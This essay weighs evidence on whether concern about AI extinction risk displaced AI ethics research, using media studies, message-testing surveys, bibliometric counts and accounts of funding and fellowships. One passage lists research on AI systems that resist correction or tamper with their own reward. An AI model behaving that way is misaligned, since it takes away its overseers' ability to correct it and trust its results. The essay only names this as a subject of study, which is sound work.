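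The gloomy tone of American reporting on AI is not good evidence that campaigning about extinction risk succeeded. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories about AI were much more likely than those from the other regions to end in a warning. The words that set those stories apart included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are closer to the vocabulary of tech ethics than to that of AI safety. In North American news, 33.1% of articles about AI were negative in tone, compared with 40.8% of articles on other subjects. Once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone, the gap between North America and the other regions in cautionary stories fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

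All three studies combine more than two years of news into a single total, so they can't show whether coverage of bias fell over shorter periods. If the critics are right, stories about bias should have become rarer in, for example, the month after the extinction statement of May 2023.

People who follow the debate closely often feel that extinction dominates it. At NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, in late 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci spoke about immediate dangers such as chatbot addiction. An audience member objected that everyone already knew about these. She answered that she kept seeing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction", according to Landymore in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*. Alex Reisner, who covered the conference for The Atlantic, thought that many developers were working on tangible problems while the most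 prominent ones talked publicly about imagined ones.

These impressions are compatible with the counts, since extinction can be a large part of what the most famous people in the field say even if it is a small part of newspaper coverage. The counts also stop in October 2024, a year before the conference.

### Which warnings move the public

Warnings about extinction do badly when people have to choose between warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant picked the most and least persuasive of four messages, 15 times. This avoids the main weakness of ratings, which let people call everything important.

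Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers count themselves as part of the AI safety community and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail, which makes the result more believable. But they do want a public campaign built on everyday concerns. Three messages are also weak evidence about a whole theme, and one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

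If extinction is such a weak message, it is unlikely to distract the public from jobs or children's safety. But the six themes did not include discrimination or surveillance, and inequality, perhaps the closest to them, also scored poorly. The public may care a great deal about present harms but not much about the ones that harms-focused researchers have spent their careers studying.

Search data also suggest that a present harm can interest people in AI regulation more than the risk of extinction does. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak around the May 2023 statement, and hardly changed with the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same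 time.

Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to the same news. If they are right, concern about a present harm spread to a future one. They hope for a similar effect in policy. Legislators might adopt safety testing, independent audits and liability rules because of chatbot suicides, and those measures could later help prevent a catastrophe. The researchers also admit that search data are volatile and that legislators might adopt only shallow measures, such as age limits.

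In June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI was a minor concern, ranking below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI safety and tech-ethics research were therefore competing for public attention mainly with subjects outside AI, so a scare about the dangers one field studies could plausibly help the other.

### The surge of autumn 2026

The second wave of extinction coverage was larger than the first and began more suddenly. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* dates the escalation to July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed breaches of their own. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his posts soon "dominated headlines and cable news", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). One post had 24.1 million views.

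A jump in attention to AI safety on a known date would allow a good test of whether it displaced other concerns, if polls and counts of stories on bias, jobs, children's safety and data centres were available from the weeks before and after. Without those data, the coverage shows only whom journalists quoted and what they asked.

Much of the coverage relied on people from AI companies. Zeteo listed nine experts, all warning of extinction. Financial Express described those raising the alarm as mostly executives and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. It listed Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump as dismissing it. This fits Bender's complaint about who counts as an expert. But talk of extinction may not have caused the pattern, because company insiders also dominated the Senate hearings on AI in 2023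 and 2024, and reporters have long gone to chief executives for comment on technology.

Harms-focused researchers appeared in the press, but often to answer questions about extinction. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute alongside Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares said that everyone's death was the most likely outcome. Khlaaf replied that people must be able to "prove or disprove" a scientific claim.

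Two newsletters noticed the same narrowing. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* criticizes a debate in which only two opinions were getting through: that AI may well kill everyone, and that such warnings are marketing for AI companies. AI as Normal Technology describes a similar pair. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the magazine article that reported Bender's complaint, is close to the second opinion, since it presents extinction as a story that the industry has imposed. A critic who argues this in an interview is still using the time to discuss extinction. This is the evidence on press attention that comes closest to what the critics describe, although it shows a change in what they were asked, not a fall in the number of stories about present harms.

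Later that autumn WIRED gave a panel of experts more room to choose their own subject. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian report on the panel, describes the choices of five of them:

- Khlaaf chose the use of AI models in running nuclear systems.
- Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, chose the development of dangerous pathogens.
- Sayash Kapoor chose a temporary advantage for cyberattackers over defenders.
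- Yoshua Bengio warned about the concentration of power, and about the race between companies and between the United States and China.
- Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project chose the effects of automation on workers.

None of the five chose extinction, discrimination or surveillance as the main danger. Khlaaf chose a possible catastrophe, even though she works at one of the best-known harms-focused institutes. She objects to claims about extinction that nobody can measure, but not to studying disasters that engineers can assess.

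The surge may even have helped some campaigns against present harms. According to Big Technology, AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses, which could well delay data centre construction. People who oppose data centres because of their electricity and water use would then benefit from fears of extinction they may not share.

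## Researchers, papers and careers

Harms-focused researchers and safety researchers seldom write papers together, but there is little evidence that many people have left one field for the other. Publication counts are a poor test of whether people have moved, because they classify papers by vocabulary and end in 2025, before the largest safety grants could have affected publications. Displacement is most plausible among students, because safety organisations offer paid training to people who have not yet settled on a subject.

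### Papers in each field

Roytburg and Miller made the broadest count, collecting 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language processing, and three were more specialised. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They then used a language model to screen the title and abstract of each match and drop papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

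The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as safety, and one with only ethics terms counted as ethics. A paper on jailbreaking chatbots to produce hate speech would match both lists and count as mixed. Each author's label came from applying the same rule to all their papers together.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
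| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

The keywords worked better for safety papers than for ethics papers, so the two fields may be less equal in size than they look. In a test on papers whose subject was already known, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. If the full search missed papers at the same rates, the real totals would be closer to 3,200 for safety and 3,700 for ethics.

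The choice of conferences also affects the count. FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference (AIES) supplied 1,349 of the papers, and safety has no comparable conference of its own. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and blog posts, which safety researchers often publish, as well as journals, where many sociologists and lawyers publish. If safety researchers began sending more of their work to conferences after 2022, the count of safety papers would rise even if they wrote no more than before.

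The paper counts for 2025 are not comparable with earlier years because that year's proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, were not yet available. The two conferences supplied 1,444 papers over the previous five years, so a total for 2025 would be short by roughly 290 papers or more. The gap probably removes more safety papers than ethics papers, since the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES are not affected. Safety research could therefore seem to level off in 2025 even if it was growing.

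FAccT has published far more papers a year since 2020 than before. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* counts 942 FAccT papers from 2018 to July 2025, and Roytburg and Miller found 890 from 2020 onwards. The two counts may differ slightly in what they include, but together they imply about 25 papers a year in 2018 and 2019 and about 150 a year since. Much of that growth could have come before ChatGPT, so it doesn't rule out a slowdown afterwards. Submissions would be a better measure, because a conference can accept the same number of papers even as submissions fall.

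### Why separation is not displacement

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. They count any two coauthors as collaborators and exclude authors with only one paper. If safety and ethics authors chose partners at random, about half of their collaborations would stay within a field, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation.

The separation between safety and ethics researchers is probably less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that the corresponding figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. These two percentages produce exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation leaves out everyone who has published in both fields, and the same is true of the equivalent figures for papers. The 83.1% therefore almost certainly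 excludes the 2,328 people who have published in both fields, who make up just over half of the network.

The distances between researchers are also less striking than the headline figure. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field. The cross-field figure is below the 21.5% Roytburg and Miller would expect by chance, but slightly above the figure for pairs of ethics researchers.

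None of this shows that one field grew at the other's expense. Two fields with no authors in common could both double in size, and one of two closely connected fields could lose most of its staff to the other. If anything, a wide separation makes researchers less likely to switch, because they need contacts and a publication record in the new field.

The mixed authors would include people who switched to safety, such as someone who wrote about fairness in 2021 and reward hacking in 2024, but also people who moved the other way or always worked on both. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to put each author's papers in date order and see whether moves towards safety became more common after 2022. It would help to compare these with moves in the other direction and with departures from both fields to ordinary work on building AI.

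Even that test would be too early to show the effect of the newest funding. A student who chose a topic because of a 2026 grant might not publish on it until 2027 or later.

The public quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics hardly appears in the research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* used a language model to score how about 3,500 papers from the two fields deal with the other field. It classified 95.4% of them as not seriously engaging with the other field, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to it. Only 32 papers reject the other field's approach outright, and ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

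These small numbers are approximate. The researchers' scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and the researchers changed some of theirs after reading the model's reasons. But it is clear that most people in both fields ignore the other field in their writing. They could still have lost grants to it without ever arguing with it.

### What counts as safety research

More "safety" papers would not necessarily mean more catastrophic-risk work. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that much of the field deals with ordinary faults in present-day systems. They sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that learned from wrongly labelled pictures or fails on blurred ones. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", includes papers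 about extinction or malevolent superintelligence, along with work on machines that resist correction or tamper with their own reward.

The way they searched partly explains this result. They searched two large academic databases for AI papers that used forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common engineering term, and many people who use it have never thought about extinction. They added some influential preprints by following references from 11 well-known papers, but left out the online forums where people who fear extinction develop many of their ideas. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the growth in safety funding.

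Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broader definition of safety, and say that its association with extinction may put off researchers who work on other dangers. Schmidt Sciences funded much of Kasirzadeh's work on the study through a scheme separate from its safety research programme. *What Is AI Safety?* examines an even simpler definition, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. On that definition, nearly all of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers would also be safety papers, and it would make no sense to ask whether one field had displaced the other.

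A narrow count would mislead in the opposite direction. A donor worried about extinction may pay for research into how today's chatbots work, in the hope that the methods will help control more powerful systems later, and the resulting paper may never mention extinction. Measuring how much research this money supports would require checking who funded each paper as well as what it is about.

People could probably move most easily where the two fields overlap. Researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions, test it and give it human values, so someone who audits hiring software could use many of the same skills to test chatbots for dangerous behaviour. Research on labour conditions, the environment or the experience of people affected by AI has few equivalents on the safety side, so if safety money does draw people away, they will mostly be technical staff.

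### How the safety community recruits

Students are easier to win over than established researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) opens with an imagined computer science undergraduate interested in the ethical consequences of technology. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds online forums on the future of humanity, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time.

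Ahmed and colleagues say this closely resembles a path real people take. It also best describes how displacement might happen without anyone changing field. The student starts with a general concern about ethics, and a reading group on surveillance might have recruited her just as easily. Her choice may have depended more on whether her campus had such a group than on any argument about which risk is greater.

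Shazeda Ahmed did the research with four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. They identify four activities that hold the safety community together and spread its ideas:

- online forums and career advice, which bring people in and direct them to jobs;
- forecasting, in which people estimate when powerful AI will arrive and what it will do;
- safety research, much of which circulates on the forums;
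- prize competitions, which pay for work on questions the community considers important.

Prizes can attract people who would never apply for an academic grant. In autumn 2022 FTX's Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that improved its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Such a contest rewards people for thinking about the donor's question, whatever answer they give. After FTX went bankrupt, the prizes were unlikely to be paid, but entrants could enter their work in a similar contest that Coefficient Giving planned for 2023.

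Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community influences outsiders mainly through where its members work. These members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and policymakers in America and Europe have turned to them for solutions. This explains well how a small group became influential, but it can't show whose place they took, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the harms-focused community in depth.

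Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, edited by two people connected with Data & Society. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors argue the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If they are right, counts of conference papers miss some harms-focused work that researchers had to publish elsewhere. But the pressure they describe comes from industry and would exist even without safety donors.

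### Fellowships, university posts and nonprofits

Safety organisations have built a training route that doesn't depend on universities. Its best-known programme is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that safety has become popular in computer science departments. Other fellowships lead to policy jobs, including in Congress. Some effective altruists complain that the training route focuses too much on producing researchers.

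Not every applicant gets a place, and most of these applicants probably never considered harms-focused research. Many would otherwise have become software engineers or worked on making AI more capable. But harms-focused research is small enough that losing a few recruits matters. If safety fellowships took on 500 people a year and one in 20 would otherwise have studied fairness (both figures are invented), harms-focused research would lose 100 people over four years, equivalent to about a tenth of the authors whom Roytburg and Miller classify as ethics only.

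Harms-focused researchers have relied more on university posts and on institutes that depend on successive foundation grants. DAIR received $0.8 million to $0.9 million a year from Ford and MacArthur, in grants that lasted two or three years. That would pay for five or six people at an assumed $150,000 each. A new graduate who wants to study labour abuse may therefore have to wait for a vacancy or spend several years on a doctorate, while one willing to study loss of control can apply for a paid fellowship lasting a few months.

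Bo and colleagues say safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but favour technical methods. They suggest adding places for research with human participants, or funding similar programmes for people who study AI's social effects and governance. The second would do more for harms-focused research, because the people running a new programme could choose its topics. Places within a safety fellowship would still depend on what safety mentors wanted to supervise.

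Experienced ethics staff laid off by companies would not need a fellowship. Those with technical skills could go straight to safety organisations, where they would at least still be working on AI's dangers.

### Changing methods and labels

Bo and colleagues asked 93 experts what gets in the way of research with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. Interviews with gig workers and experiments on how people use chatbots both count as this kind of research. It is common in harms-focused work and rare in technical safety. The experts rated each barrier from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact):

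| Barrier | Technical | Social and technical | Governance | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Effect on career | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The last column also includes ten people who work on moral and philosophical questions. Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6. The groups did not differ significantly on funding, so technical researchers, who are closest to the safety donors, found money for human studies about as scarce as everyone else did. The survey covered only this kind of research, so its results are not evidence that both fields are equally well funded.

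Cost gives researchers a reason to change methods whatever they think about extinction, so a field can lose research on real people's experiences even if nobody leaves it. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, and described a colleague who ran large studies of people but wanted to go back to testing models on a computer, which takes a few months and reliably produces a result. Another interviewee had to give up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant.

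Safety grants may add to this pressure. Bo and colleagues say that calls for technical proposals, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British AI institute's Alignment Project, discourage researchers from even drafting proposals about people. Grant records would not include these unwritten proposals. But Bo and colleagues base this claim on their reading of the calls' wording, and one of their interviewees, who reviews grant applications, has seen promising movement towards funding research on AI's social side.

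Some interviewees also disguised their interests or worried about how their work looked. A doctoral student interested in social questions said they planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The student's supervisor wanted better benchmark scores and artificial general intelligence, so the pressure came from ambition to build AI rather than concern about its risks. Another student thought research on how people use computers would appeal more to safety researchers if the people doing it changed their vocabulary and stated motives. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would see her as "just here because I'm a woman".

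In these cases the pressure came from supervisors and colleagues, and none of the three describes relabelling work to win a safety grant. But they show that a researcher can change the label on a project without changing its substance. If researchers do the same for donors, keyword counts will show a move into safety when the work is largely unchanged. Keyword counts could also miss a real move into safety, because a researcher may keep "fairness" in a title while spending most of the week on work a safety donor funds.

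Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together. One governance researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". A fairness researcher who had left the field for a bank job in 2024 would probably not have attended, though careers like hers would best show whether people were pushed out.
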